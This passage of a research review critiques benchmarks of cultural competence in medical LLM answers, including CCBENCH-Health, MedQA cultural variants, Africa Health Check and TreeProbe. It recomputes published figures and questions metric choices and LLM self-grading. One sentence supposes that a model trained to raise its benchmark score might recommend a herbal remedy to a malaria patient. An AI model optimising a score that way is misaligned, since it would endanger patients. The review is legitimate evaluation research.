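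The published scores for the question alone do not match the published rates. GPT-5.2's rates of 0.035 and 0.473 have a harmonic mean of 0.065, nearly twice the 0.036 in the table. The other four models' scores in that column are also too low, while every score in the other three columns matches its rates. The rates are probably right, because weighting GPT-5.2's by the number of norms of each kind gives an overall success rate of 0.247, close to the published 0.248. With the corrected score, the conversations raised GPT-5.2's score by a factor of about 1.8, rather than the 3.2 implied by the table.

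According to the abstract, even the best models respond appropriately only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. This is the overall share of checklist items met, which was 28.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 with the conversations, not the share of answers that fully suited the patient.

Models did worst with Afghan patients, with an average score of 0.088 and low follow and avoid rates. Māori patients had notably high avoid rates and the best results on every health topic. The researchers suggest that Māori words and customs are distinctive enough for a model to notice, and that training data cover cultures unevenly, but they tested neither explanation. The differences in scores also partly reflect differences in the lists of norms. The Māori list includes plain language and checking that the person has understood, which a good answer might do for anyone, while the Afghan list includes a preference for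 a female voice, which a written answer can hardly provide.

### What the avoid rate rewards

GPT-5.2 met 47.3 per cent of the avoid items when it had no information about the patient. If a patient who does not keep halal asks about a rash, an answer about skin cream that never mentions food will probably pass the halal item. The same answer fails if the patient does keep halal and the checklist calls for some recognition of it. Part of a model's avoid rate therefore comes from not mentioning culture.

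Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge that models appear to resist stereotypes mainly because their default answers contain no cultural markers. They still label the avoid rate "stereotype resistance" and count it towards the score. They also conclude that models adapt more easily to people who avoid norms than to people who follow them.

The changes from the no-context baseline show the opposite pattern. When the researchers stated the norms outright, GPT-5.2's follow rate rose by 19 points and its avoid rate by only 4. Gemini's follow rate rose by 25 points and its avoid rate by 1. DeepSeek-R1's follow rate rose by 21 points while its avoid rate fell by 10, and Llama's follow rate rose by 13 while its avoid rate fell by 14. The models adapted mostly to the norms that patients follow. Two of them became worse at leaving out norms that patients don't follow, perhaps because an instruction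 that mentions halal food makes a model more likely to bring it up even when the patient doesn't keep halal.

Models also adapted less to patients who follow more norms. The researchers suggest that models treat these patients as outliers, but the gap between the rates for followed and avoided norms would produce the same pattern even if they did not. At GPT-5.2's rates, a patient who follows 12 norms and avoids 4 would have 18 per cent of their items met, while one who follows 4 and avoids 12 would have 40 per cent met.

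One remedy would be to score a model's responses to patients in pairs. The model would get credit for a norm only if it accommodated the norm for the patient who follows it and left it out for the patient who avoids it. A generic answer would then score close to zero, and a higher score would be evidence that the model had used information about the individual patient.

### Inferring a preference and acting on it

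CCBENCH-Health is meant to test inference, but the need to infer a patient's norms explains only a small part of GPT-5.2's shortfall. The model met 6.5 per cent of the follow items when it had to infer the norms and 22.2 per cent when it could read them, which still left about 78 per cent unmet.

In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) found a similar gap on questions with clear right answers. They wrote conversations containing hints about the user's country, such as a thermometer bought from the French shop Fnac, and then had the user ask about a picture. The model should answer in that country's units, so a French user should get Celsius and an American one Fahrenheit. A text search can check the unit, so the test needs no LLM judge.

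With one hint, models named the right country about 80 per cent of the time, and with two they almost always did. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. Without any hint, 30 to 60 per cent of their units were right, because they could guess a plausible unit from the picture. Miao and colleagues show this baseline next to the other results, so readers can see how much the hints added.

When the researchers told models to work out the user's background before answering, the gap nearly closed for the larger models but not for the smaller ones. A similar instruction in CCBENCH-Health raised GPT-5.2's follow rate only to 10.3 per cent. Units are an easier case, since a French user almost certainly wants Celsius, whereas a model that has inferred that someone uses herbal remedies must still determine whether to mention them in an answer about a sprained ankle.

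The way a model stores earlier conversations may matter too. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) placed six open models in a simulated social world with five cultures, where they had to learn unstated norms from experience. The models adapted better when they consolidated their memory after a whole session rather than after every turn. Smaller models again recognised norms without acting on them. In CCBENCH-Health, a model simply receives the 18 conversations before the question, and a chatbot that keeps notes on its users might do better.

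### Whether an answer should accommodate every norm

The scoring counts every unmet item as a failure, but some items would be strange to include in an answer. One Chinese norm is to avoid appointments on the 4th, 14th and 24th, because the number four is associated with death, and another is reluctance to donate organs. One Nepali norm is to treat the left hand as polluted. GPT-5.2 selected the forum questions because it rated each one relevant to more than 90 per cent of the norms. Those ratings seem too high, since few questions about acne or a cough have anything to do with organ donation.

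An answer that included all 16 items for a Chinese patient would read like the lists of traits that Kleinman and Benson objected to, and could also make unsupported attributions. GPT-5.2's follow rate of 22 per cent with the norms stated outright may therefore include some good judgement about what to leave out, which the scoring cannot distinguish from neglect.

Other norms describe obstacles to care more than preferences about it. Some simulated Chinese and Vietnamese patients stop taking prescribed medicine once they feel better. Some Burmese patients wait until an illness is severe before seeking help, and some Afghan patients eat a lot of sugar and drink little water. "Accommodating" the habit of stopping medicine early could mean helping the patient do so, which could do harm, or explaining without scorn why they should finish the course, which would be good care. Varadarajan and colleagues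 published their grading instructions but not the checklists, so readers cannot see which kind of answer GPT-5.2 rewarded.

A chatbot may be unable to honestly promise what a few norms require. Some Afghan patients want explicit reassurance early on that their health information will stay private. An AI company may store conversations or have staff review them, in which case giving that reassurance would meet the item but mislead the patient. The norm of deferring to a husband or father is difficult for a different reason, because a woman may want her husband involved in one decision but not in another, and a single "follow" state covers both.

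None of the four measures covers clinical correctness. One recommendation in the examples the researchers gave the grader is to move a patient's medication to after sunset during Ramadan. An answer that tells the patient to take it at the usual times fails, but it could be the medically sound one if the drug has to be taken every eight hours. The patient would then need a doctor's advice on whether to change the drug or the fast, and an answer earns no credit on the checklist for saying so.

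In another of the grader's examples, an answer recommends taking the medicine after the evening meal and does not mention Ramadan. It passes because the advice happens to fit the fast. This is reasonable if the test is only meant to check whether the advice would suit the patient. But the model may have given this advice without inferring that the patient was fasting, so a pass is not evidence that it made the inference.

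The grader also had instructions to lean towards failing answers that were vague or only partly met a recommendation. This probably penalizes replies that first ask whether the patient plans to fast.

### One model as writer and judge

GPT-5.2 wrote the conversations, helped to select the questions, wrote the checklists and graded the answers, including its own. Any quirk in how it represents a Nepali patient's speech could therefore affect the whole test. If it associates a norm with a certain phrase, it can write that phrase into the checklist and then grade answers on whether they include it. A model that accommodated the patient in another way might get no credit.

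To check the grading, Varadarajan and colleagues had two people annotate 50 responses. The annotators agreed with each other 74 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 agreed with one 64 per cent of the time and the other 62 per cent. The researchers call this moderate-to-high agreement and consider the scoring a robust proxy for human judgement.

That seems too generous, because chance alone could produce much of this agreement. The researchers give no kappa for this step, but it can be roughly estimated. If the judge and the annotator each passed 29 per cent of items, which is close to GPT-5.2's overall rate with the conversations, they would agree by chance 59 per cent of the time (0.29² + 0.71²). The observed agreement of 64 per cent would then give a kappa of about 0.13. If each passed half of the items, kappa would be 0.28. Both values are low, and with only 50 responses the true agreement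 could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

The two people did not agree especially well either. Part of the disagreement may come from the criterion, since it is often unclear whether a sentence about "involving those close to you" accommodates a wish to consult elders. The researchers would need to define more exactly what counts as meeting a recommendation, or have members of the six communities decide, because a better judge would not resolve that ambiguity. Samiksha, the Indian test of health chatbots, used human raters from the community alongside LLM judges.

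A model that grades its own answers may also favour them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on tasks where a program can check whether an answer meets each item. Some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to wrongly pass an answer on an item it had failed if they had written the answer themselves. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, self-preference shifted models' scores by as much as 10 points. In CCBENCH-Health, GPT-5.2 leads Gemini by only 4 points in the overall share of items met with the conversations, so the order of the models is uncertain. Self-preference cannot explain why every model's follow rate is so low, since a judge that favours itself would have raised its own rate. Pombal and colleagues report that using several judges reduces the bias but does not remove it.

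The simulated patients' preferences may also be easier to infer than those of real patients. *PSI-Bench*, a method for evaluating simulated patients with depression, draws on research in which such patients were too cooperative and improved too quickly. Its 2026 paper warns that this can inflate the scores of the system they talk to. The patients in CCBENCH-Health never react to the final answer, so they cannot inflate its score by being agreeable, but GPT-5.2 wrote their conversations specifically to reveal their norms. Real people may mention a family elder once in six months, or behave differently with a chatbot than with a doctor, which would probably make their preferences harder to infer.

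### How much the method can change the result

Small changes in method have overturned other measurements of culture in language models. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined cultural alignment, which is how closely a model's values match those common in a culture. Researchers often measure it by giving a model a questionnaire written for people. Khan and colleagues put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's full text instead of its number.

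These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure was the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, so a change of layout could matter more than a typical difference between nations. In a second experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before giving a rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions.

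The researchers also asked models to answer as a typical person from a given country. On average, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was about six times the gap between the answers of people from different countries. Optimising the prompt reduced this to about twice. The average opinions of Mexicans would generally have been a better stand-in for Nigerians' opinions than the answers of a model told to answer as a Nigerian.

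In their clearest example, Khan and colleagues tested an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued people's lives differently depending on their nationality. They reproduced an unequal ranking when the model had to choose whom to save, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option for every pair of countries. The apparent hierarchy therefore depended on forcing the model to choose.

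Later work supports the warning about surveys. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that the choice of prompt and measure can make a model's values look more or less like people's than they are. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared 12 models and found that noise from the method exceeded the difference between the models for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question.

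These studies measured the values that models express, whereas CCBENCH-Health measures advice to a particular person, so their results do not show that its scores are unstable. Khan and colleagues say that evaluations of cultural alignment are not fundamentally invalid, and recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and have others try to break the results. Like the questionnaire about lives, CCBENCH-Health does not test whether a model avoids pushing a practice on a patient who is neutral about it. An answer that pressed traditional Māori medicine on someone indifferent to it would not be penalised, because the researchers drop neutral norms from the checklist.

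Random variation between answers is probably a minor problem in CCBENCH-Health, since each model's score averages over 3,120 of them. The choice of judge and the wording of the checklists could matter much more. Researchers could test both without collecting new answers, by having a second model write the checklists and a third model grade the existing answers against them. If the scores moved by more than the few points that separate GPT-5.2 from Gemini, the ranking would be unreliable. If the follow rates stayed below 10 per cent under every judge, the central finding would be more secure.

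All five models are older than today's strongest, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones by early December 2026. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about what current chatbots can do. If a newer model scored higher, it might be better at noticing that a patient is fasting, or it might just be more willing to mention irrelevant cultural details, such as unlucky dates in an answer about a cough.

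## Medical questions with a cultural detail added

CCBENCH-Health does not score medical correctness, but researchers can test this by adding a cultural detail to a multiple-choice question and checking whether a model still picks the right option. Two recent papers use this method. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (Rezaei and Shakeri, 2026) counts it as an error if the detail changes the model's diagnosis, while *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts it as bias if a model keeps favouring Western treatments for patients in African countries. A model that ignored culture altogether would therefore lose no marks on the first test but do badly on the second.

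### A detail that should not change the diagnosis

Rezaei and Shakeri took 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, and had a language model write nine cultural versions of each, three each for Indigenous Canadians, Middle Eastern Muslims and Southeast Asians. For each group, one version changed only the patient's identity label, one only the situation, and one both. A tenth version added a neutral sentence saying that the patient had arrived with a family member and shown ID at registration. Including the originals, there were 1,650 questions.

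One original question concerns a 39-year-old man whose chest pain and nausea began half an hour earlier at a local bar. One version adds only a label, making him a 39-year-old Muslim man. Another changes only the situation, so that the pain starts after a heavy meal at a religious gathering. A third combines the two, describing a Muslim man whose pain starts at a religious gathering. In versions for other groups, an Indigenous patient's pain starts at a community gathering and a Southeast Asian patient's at a family wedding. A clinician reviewed every version and confirmed that the correct answer had stayed the same.

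The example also shows how hard it is to add a cultural detail without adding medical information. A bar suggests alcohol, and a heavy meal suggests a stomach problem. Such hints can weaken the evidence for the correct option without making it wrong, and a model that was already unsure might then change its answer for a medical reason. Rezaei and Shakeri acknowledge that some of the added context may carry such hints.

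They tested five models, including two sizes of MedGemma, Google's medical model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models answered with only an option. The last three columns are averages over the three groups.

| Model | Original | Neutral sentence | Label | Situation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 90.7 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 86.9 |
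| MedGemma 27B | 72.0 | 72.7 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| MedGemma 4B | 54.0 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 53.3 | 50.0 |

The neutral sentence is the right comparison because any added text might distract a model. That sentence alone lowered Llama's score by four points. Compared with the neutral sentence, the label alone lowered the scores of four of the five models by less than one point, and the situation alone had about as small an effect. The label and situation together lowered scores by between about 3 and 7 points.

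The accuracy figures don't support Rezaei and Shakeri's conclusion that models are more sensitive to identity labels than to context. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with a label alone than on the original questions, and lost nearly six points only when the label was combined with context. The combination may matter because the two details reinforce each other and make culture look relevant to the case, or simply because it adds more text than the neutral version does. A control with two neutral details would help separate these explanations.

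Larger studies also find little effect from a religious label alone. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, added one sentence about the patient's religion, sexual orientation or both to 2,364 MedQA questions and tested nine models. "The patient is Muslim" lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 0.6 points, and "Catholic" and "atheist" had similar effects. Few of the religion-related changes across the nine models were statistically significant. "The patient identifies as homosexual" lowered accuracy more, by 1.4 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.2 for OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model.

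### What happens to individual answers

Net accuracy hides some of the changes, because wrong answers can become right as others become wrong. Rezaei and Shakeri therefore also report a flip rate, the share of answers that change, and a harmful flip rate:

Harmful flip rate = answers that go from right to wrong / answers that were right originally

They calculated both rates from a second round, which used 147 of the questions and had the models write two or three sentences of explanation before choosing. GPT-5.2 got 134 of them right in their original form. When an Indigenous label and situation were added to the questions, it changed 14 answers. Nine went from right to wrong, a harmful flip rate of 6.7 per cent. Four went from wrong to right and one from one wrong option to another, so its score fell by only five questions.

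Models would change some answers by chance even if the question stayed the same. Adding the neutral sentence should show how many, but those results look wrong. Four of the five models supposedly changed none of their 147 answers. One of the four was Llama, which changed at least a fifth of its answers in nearly every cultural version. Llama's score had also fallen four points with the same neutral sentence in the first round. Asking each original question twice would give a more believable baseline.

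The explanations suggest why answers change. GPT-5.2, used as an LLM judge, flagged those that referred to the patient's identity or culture. Rezaei and Shakeri manually reviewed flagged explanations and found unsupported claims in some that a disease was more common in the patient's group, and in others that the cause was a diet or lifestyle the question had never mentioned. These claims drew attention away from the findings that should have settled the diagnosis.

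The abstract reports that more than half of the explanations that mentioned culture ended in a wrong answer. The paper's counts are less reliable than this suggests. For MedGemma 4B, given only the situation, the figure is 44 per cent. For DeepSeek-R1, given both the label and the situation, the researchers count 210 culture-related errors, but its accuracy in the same round implies only about 56 errors of any kind. Even correct counts would not show that mentioning culture caused the errors, because models might mention it more often when a question is hard.

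Some diseases are more common in some groups, so a label is evidence, but it's usually weak evidence compared with symptoms and test results. Suppose the findings make diagnosis A 20 times as likely as diagnosis B, and B is twice as common in the patient's group as elsewhere. The odds become 20 / 2, or 10 to 1, and A is still the answer. The label should change the diagnosis only when the case was already close, and exam writers try to avoid close cases.

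### A default to Western medicine as bias

Africa Health Check tests models on herbal medicine, which many people in African countries use but which a model trained mainly on Western text may leave out. Nimo and colleagues collected more than 100 plant remedies from ten countries and turned them into multiple-choice questions. In one, a 25-year-old man from Cameroon has malaria, and the model must choose the most appropriate commonly used traditional plant. The options are two plants, *Chamaerops humilis* and *Spilanthes oleracea*, and two drugs, chloroquine and metformin. The answer key marks *Spilanthes oleracea* as correct. The other plant appears elsewhere in the collection as a Moroccan remedy for digestive disorders, and metformin is a diabetes drug.

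The researchers tested five medical models on these questions, first showing them the four options without the patient's details, then the full question. The figures are percentages of answers.

| Model | Right plant, options only | Right plant, full question | Wrong plant, full question | Either drug, full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 26.4 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 1.9 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 26.5 | 47.9 | 37.1 | 15.0 |
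| OpenBioLLM 70B | 39.1 | 48.9 | 37.2 | 13.9 |
| UltraMedical 8B | 27.2 | 47.9 | 37.1 | 15.0 |
| UltraMedical 70B | 24.6 | 52.4 | 37.8 | 9.9 |

Every model scored higher with the full question, but that question asks outright for a plant. A model that used only that cue would choose between the two plants at random and score 50 per cent. When the models chose a plant, they chose the right one between 50 and 58 per cent of the time, so the higher scores evidently came mostly from the word "plant" and very little from knowledge of which plant people use for what. The published full-question results for the two 8B models are identical in every column, which is probably a copying error.

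The options-only version can't reveal much about bias because it includes no patient to treat. Its results also don't show a general preference for Western medicine. OpenBioLLM 70B chose a plant 79 per cent of the time, and the other four models were close to even.

A third version added false notes to the options, such as that chloroquine had been used for centuries in European folk medicine. Scores rose, by as much as 10 points for OpenBioLLM 70B, and Nimo and colleagues conclude that superficial cultural cues had swayed the models. A simpler explanation is that this version also told the models to choose the "traditional remedy". OpenBioLLM 70B chose drugs 2.2 per cent of the time, down from 13.9 per cent, and this drop accounts for more of the gain than any improvement in telling the plants apart.

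### The Cultural Bias Score

The evidence for a Western default comes from a fill-in-the-blank task. Each prompt describes a patient and leaves the treatment blank, and the researchers compare how probable the model finds two ways of filling it, one herbal and one Western. The Cultural Bias Score (CBS), which Tarek Naous and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the share of prompts for which the Western treatment is at least as probable:

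CBS = (1 / N) × Σ 1[log P(Western | prompt) ≥ log P(herbal | prompt)]

N is the number of prompts, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. P is a probability. Because treatment names differ in length, the researchers average the logarithm of P over the pieces of each name. These logarithms are negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable answer.

Nimo and colleagues added a companion metric, Cultural Bias Attribution (CBA), to find out whether the prompt's cultural details produce the preference. They use a technique called integrated gradients, which gives each word in the prompt a share of the credit for the model's output. The comparison is with the same prompt stripped of cultural information. For each treatment, the shares add up to roughly the change in its log probability when the cultural information goes in. If IG is that total,

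CBA = (1 / N) × Σ 1[IG(Western) ≥ IG(herbal)]

Here is a made-up example with four prompts.

| Prompt | Log P, Western | Log P, herbal | Counts towards CBS | IG, Western | IG, herbal | Counts towards CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −2.5 | 1 | +0.8 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | 1 | +0.1 | +1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.6 | −1.9 | 0 | −0.2 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.1 | −3.0 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.2 | 1 |

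CBS = 3 / 4 = 0.75

CBA = 2 / 4 = 0.50

In the second prompt, the cultural details made the herbal treatment much more probable, but it remained slightly less probable than the Western one. This counts as bias under CBS but not under CBA. Neither metric accounts for the size of the gap, so the near tie in the second prompt adds as much to CBS as the wide gap in the fourth.

Nimo and colleagues ran this task on the three smaller models. With no examples in the prompt, BioMistral had a CBS of about 0.73, and OpenBioLLM and UltraMedical were at about 0.80. Adding a few worked examples lowered the score, mostly by 0.05 to 0.20. Giving the model an explicit role can reduce the preference in one model and strengthen it in another. With this prompt, BioMistral's score fell to about 0.63 and OpenBioLLM's was moderate, but UltraMedical scored very high on both metrics.

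A high CBS may partly reflect how often words occur in print. "Chloroquine" is far more common in medical text than "*Spilanthes oleracea*", and a model could assign it a higher probability for that reason alone. Scoring the same pairs of names in sentences unrelated to treatment would show how much of the preference remains.

CBA is also easy to misread. Under the formula Nimo and colleagues use, a high CBA means that the cultural details usually helped the Western treatment at least as much as the herbal one. Yet they interpret a high CBA with a moderate CBS as a sign that good prompts can move a model towards local remedies.

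All five models specialise in medicine and are based on general models released in 2024 or earlier. *AfriMed-QA* (2024), which collected 15,000 questions from medical schools in 16 African countries, found that biomedical models did worse than general ones. Nimo and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to larger frontier models.

### Correct because people use it, or because it works

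Rezaei and Shakeri took their correct answers from a licensing exam. The exam's key reflects what medical authorities accept as the best diagnosis or treatment, and the clinician only had to confirm that the cultural detail didn't change the answer. This standard works better for diagnoses than for treatments, because the answers in an American key may depend on drugs and tests that a clinic elsewhere doesn't have.

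To decide which plants counted as correct answers, Nimo and colleagues took remedies from English-language studies published from 2020 to 2024. They say they kept only those with published outcomes and safety comparable to an established Western treatment, but their screening checklist is looser. It requires an African plant, a described preparation and dose, and a study design that meets a minimum standard of evidence. Safety data and a control group are optional. The researchers concede that the plant remedy and the Western treatment may not always be equivalent.

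The questions ask for a "commonly used" plant, which suggests they test knowledge of custom rather than of medical effect. That is a reasonable thing to test, and a model that answers "chloroquine" has failed to answer the question. But a developer would be wrong to treat the score as a measure of good advice. If *Spilanthes oleracea* is correct because Cameroonians use it, it can be correct without clearing the parasite, and untreated malaria can kill within days. A model trained to raise its score could learn to recommend the plant to someone who had asked only what to take.

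Chloroquine would be poor advice too, because the malaria parasite that causes most deaths in Africa is widely resistant to it. The recommended treatments combine other drugs with a derivative of artemisinin, which chemists first extracted from a plant used in Chinese medicine. Artemisinin derivatives are recommended because they worked in trials, and a traditional remedy from Cameroon could be recommended for the same reason.

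A test can avoid the problem by stating that it measures knowledge of a tradition. *TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,719 questions on Tibetan medicine, which explains illness through three humours. An answer is correct if at least four of a panel of five physicians judged it faithful to the classical Tibetan texts. The team removed questions that readers might mistake for medical advice. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 scored 58 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41 per cent without an example to follow.

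Each of those questions has three wrong options, one each from Tibetan medicine, Chinese medicine and biomedicine. Zhang and colleagues report that models' errors drift towards Chinese medicine and biomedicine. But those two systems supply two of the three wrong options, so random errors would favour them by 2 to 1. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual for such measures, the models' ratios of these errors to Tibetan ones ran from about 1.6 to 2.5, which is weak evidence of drift.

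A more convincing follow-up experiment used questions that a model had already answered correctly and offered the right treatment from each of the three systems. Most models kept the Tibetan answer 72 to 85 per cent of the time, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did so only half the time. When the researchers replaced the Chinese option with one that was wrong even in Chinese medicine, DeepSeek chose it in 40.5 per cent of cases and the Tibetan answer in 24 per cent. Chinese medicine, like Western medicine, can therefore displace a smaller tradition in a model's answers.

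### When a cultural detail should change the answer

Rezaei and Shakeri's demand for a constant answer is compatible with Nimo and colleagues' demand for a local one, because the two demands concern different parts of an answer. A cultural detail may be relevant to the diagnosis, to the treatment options, only to how the advice is given, or to none of these.

| Detail | Bears on | What should change | What should stay the same |
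|---|---|---|---|
| A woman with a fever has just returned from a village in Cameroon | Diagnosis | Malaria becomes more likely, so she needs a test | The same advice goes to any traveller, whatever their ethnicity |
| A man with malaria is drinking a herbal preparation | Treatment options | Someone checks whether it is safe alongside his drugs | The diagnosis and the need for effective drugs |
| A patient wants an uncle present when the doctor explains | How to give advice | Who hears the explanation | The diagnosis and the treatment |
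| Chest pain begins during evening prayer at a mosque | None of these | Nothing | Everything |

A detail can fall into different rows in different cases. If the man's herbal preparation could be causing his symptoms, it also bears on the diagnosis. A fast matters medically because the person has not eaten, as it would before an operation. One way to check a model is to keep the physical fact and change the label. Advice on the effects of 14 hours without food should stay the same whether the person is Muslim, Hindu or waiting for surgery, although the options for ending the fast may differ.

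The distinction also explains why developers can't solve the problem by deleting every cultural detail from a model's input. If they deleted the mention of the herbal preparation, for example, the model's output could not include a warning about it. Testoni and Calixto point out that information about identity can be clinically relevant and may remain implicit in the rest of a patient's notes.

A good test would therefore require the same model to change its answer when a detail matters clinically and keep it otherwise. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried this with six models on 150 MedQA questions, asking each model to make the smallest clinical change that would make another option correct. Only 25 per cent of attempts succeeded. In one success, a model raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct starting dose of the blood thinner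 heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman and gave the same answer as before.

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also put a patient's race and sex at the start of each question, and 20 per cent of the answers changed. This figure is a poor estimate of bias because their program sometimes introduced a 45-year-old patient before a question about a newborn, and no clinician checked the results. Using both tests is still useful, because a model that ignored every change would pass the one where answers should stay the same but fail the one where weight and dose should change them.

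### What multiple choice leaves out

The man from Cameroon needs a reply that tells him to get tested and start a recommended drug quickly, asks whether he is taking anything else, and says whether he can safely continue with it. None of the options offers this reply. Africa Health Check makes the model choose between a plant and a drug, although many patients use both. The model can't earn marks for refusing the choice or asking how ill he is, and choosing the correct letter doesn't show whether the model's explanation would insult him.

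Testoni and Calixto removed the options from their questions and had three models answer in their own words. GPT-5.1's accuracy without any added identity fell from 89 to 69 per cent, although some reasonable answers may have been marked wrong because they didn't match the old key. Adding the word "homosexual" now lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points instead of 1.4. In one case it had correctly traced a patient's kidney failure to liver disease, but with that word added it attributed the failure to HIV, which nothing in the case supported. The original options might have prevented that mistake. Each open question still ends after one reply, so the test can't show whether a model would have asked about HIV before assuming it, or corrected itself when the patient objected.

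## How models read culturally specific descriptions of distress

Exam questions describe symptoms in medical English, so they can't test whether a model understands patients' own words. A chatbot may greet a patient correctly and know their festivals but still misunderstand what is wrong.

Shona speakers in Zimbabwe talk about *kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much". According to *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa*, the word can name both a symptom of emotional illness and its cause. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, lists it as an idiom of distress, and more than 130 studies from around the world mention similar expressions.

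### Three ways to misread "thinking too much"

Suppose a man in Harare writes to a chatbot: "I am thinking too much since I lost my job, and I do not sleep." A model could make at least three errors.

One is literal translation, where the model takes the phrase as ordinary English and gives him tips for people who overanalyse decisions. This is more likely in languages with little training text. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites research in which strong models handled figurative expressions well in widely used languages but struggled in others. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) gives the example "my head dey heavy", which may express tiredness or low mood. A model that took this phrase literally would offer advice about headaches.

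Another error is to treat the phrase as a diagnosis and tell the man that he has depression. He may have it, but the phrase doesn't establish that, any more than "heart-mind problems" does in Nepal. The diagnosis also ignores his own account if he believes that the thinking is making him ill.

The most dangerous error is failing to recognise an emergency. *My home is (now) at peace*, a study of a self-help programme for South Sudanese refugee men in Uganda, quotes a participant who called himself "a victim of suicide because of over thinking". A chatbot can't treat every mention of thinking too much as an emergency, but it can ask whether the person is having thoughts of ending their life.

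In *Lost without translation*, Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models misread 247 phrases from 11 languages spoken in India. Most came from mental health professionals, who reported how patients describe their mood. Each phrase described one of four states: depression, normal mood, euphoric mania or dysphoric mania, in which the person is agitated and unhappy. The models converted each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. A program then sorted the embeddings into four groups, which should have matched the four moods.

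When a model built for Indian languages made embeddings of the phrases in their native scripts, the groups matched the moods for 31 per cent of phrases. Labelling every phrase as "depressed" would have matched 30 per cent. When bilingual psychiatrists translated the phrases into English and a Google model made the embeddings, the figure rose to 81 per cent.

Shivaprakash and colleagues go too far in concluding that current models can't meaningfully represent moods expressed in Indian languages. Translations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself a language model, did almost as well as the psychiatrists', at 80 per cent, so Gemini evidently preserved most of the emotional meaning. The program may also have sorted the untranslated phrases by language rather than mood, which it couldn't do once they were all in English.

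### Bodily symptoms in the East, emotional ones in the West

*Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reproduce a difference that clinical researchers have reported for decades. Depressed people in many East Asian settings are said to complain more of somatic (bodily) symptoms, such as tiredness or pain, and those in Western countries more of sadness or loss of interest. In a 2001 comparison by Gordon Parker and colleagues, 60 per cent of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with somatic symptoms, against 13 per cent of white Australians. The usual explanation is that a bodily complaint is a safer way to ask for help where mental illness carries heavy stigma.

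The researchers told each model that it was a Japanese, Chinese, Indian, American, Canadian or Australian person with depression. It then had to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14. Five counted as somatic: tiredness, disturbed sleep, changes in weight or appetite, agitation, and genital or urinary symptoms. The other nine counted as psychological. A second version of the prompt also told the model to consider what people from its culture would be likely to express. GPT-4o and four small open models answered each prompt 100 times. The measure was:

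Alignment = somatic share for Eastern personas − somatic share for Western personas

Any value above zero counted as agreement with the clinical findings. With English prompts, only 3 of the 30 combinations of model, prompt and number of choices passed, all with a single choice. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of chosen symptoms that were somatic.

| Model and prompt | Symptoms chosen | Western personas, English | Eastern personas, English | Eastern personas, local language |
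|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, nationality only | 1 | 67 | 64 | 46 |
| GPT-4o, told to consider culture | 1 | 38 | 73 | 51 |
| GPT-4o, told to consider culture | 5 | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version), nationality only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version), nationality only | 5 | 40 | 39 | 62 |

With the instruction to consider culture, GPT-4o's alignment was 35 points when it chose one symptom, but −3 when it chose five. Models mostly selected the same few symptoms for everyone. Across the English prompts, they chose tiredness and depressed mood about 60 per cent of the times they could have, and almost never chose suicidal thoughts. Some of this is reasonable, since depressed mood is one of the two core symptoms of depression in DSM-5 and the prompt doesn't describe a particular person.

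Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi raised alignment in 15 of the 30 combinations, but the average change was only about half a percentage point. Alignment rose every time for DeepSeek and fell every time for GPT-4o. Sakai and colleagues never gave a Western persona a prompt in one of these languages, so DeepSeek may associate bodily symptoms with Chinese people, or it may choose more of them whenever the prompt is in Chinese, regardless of persona.

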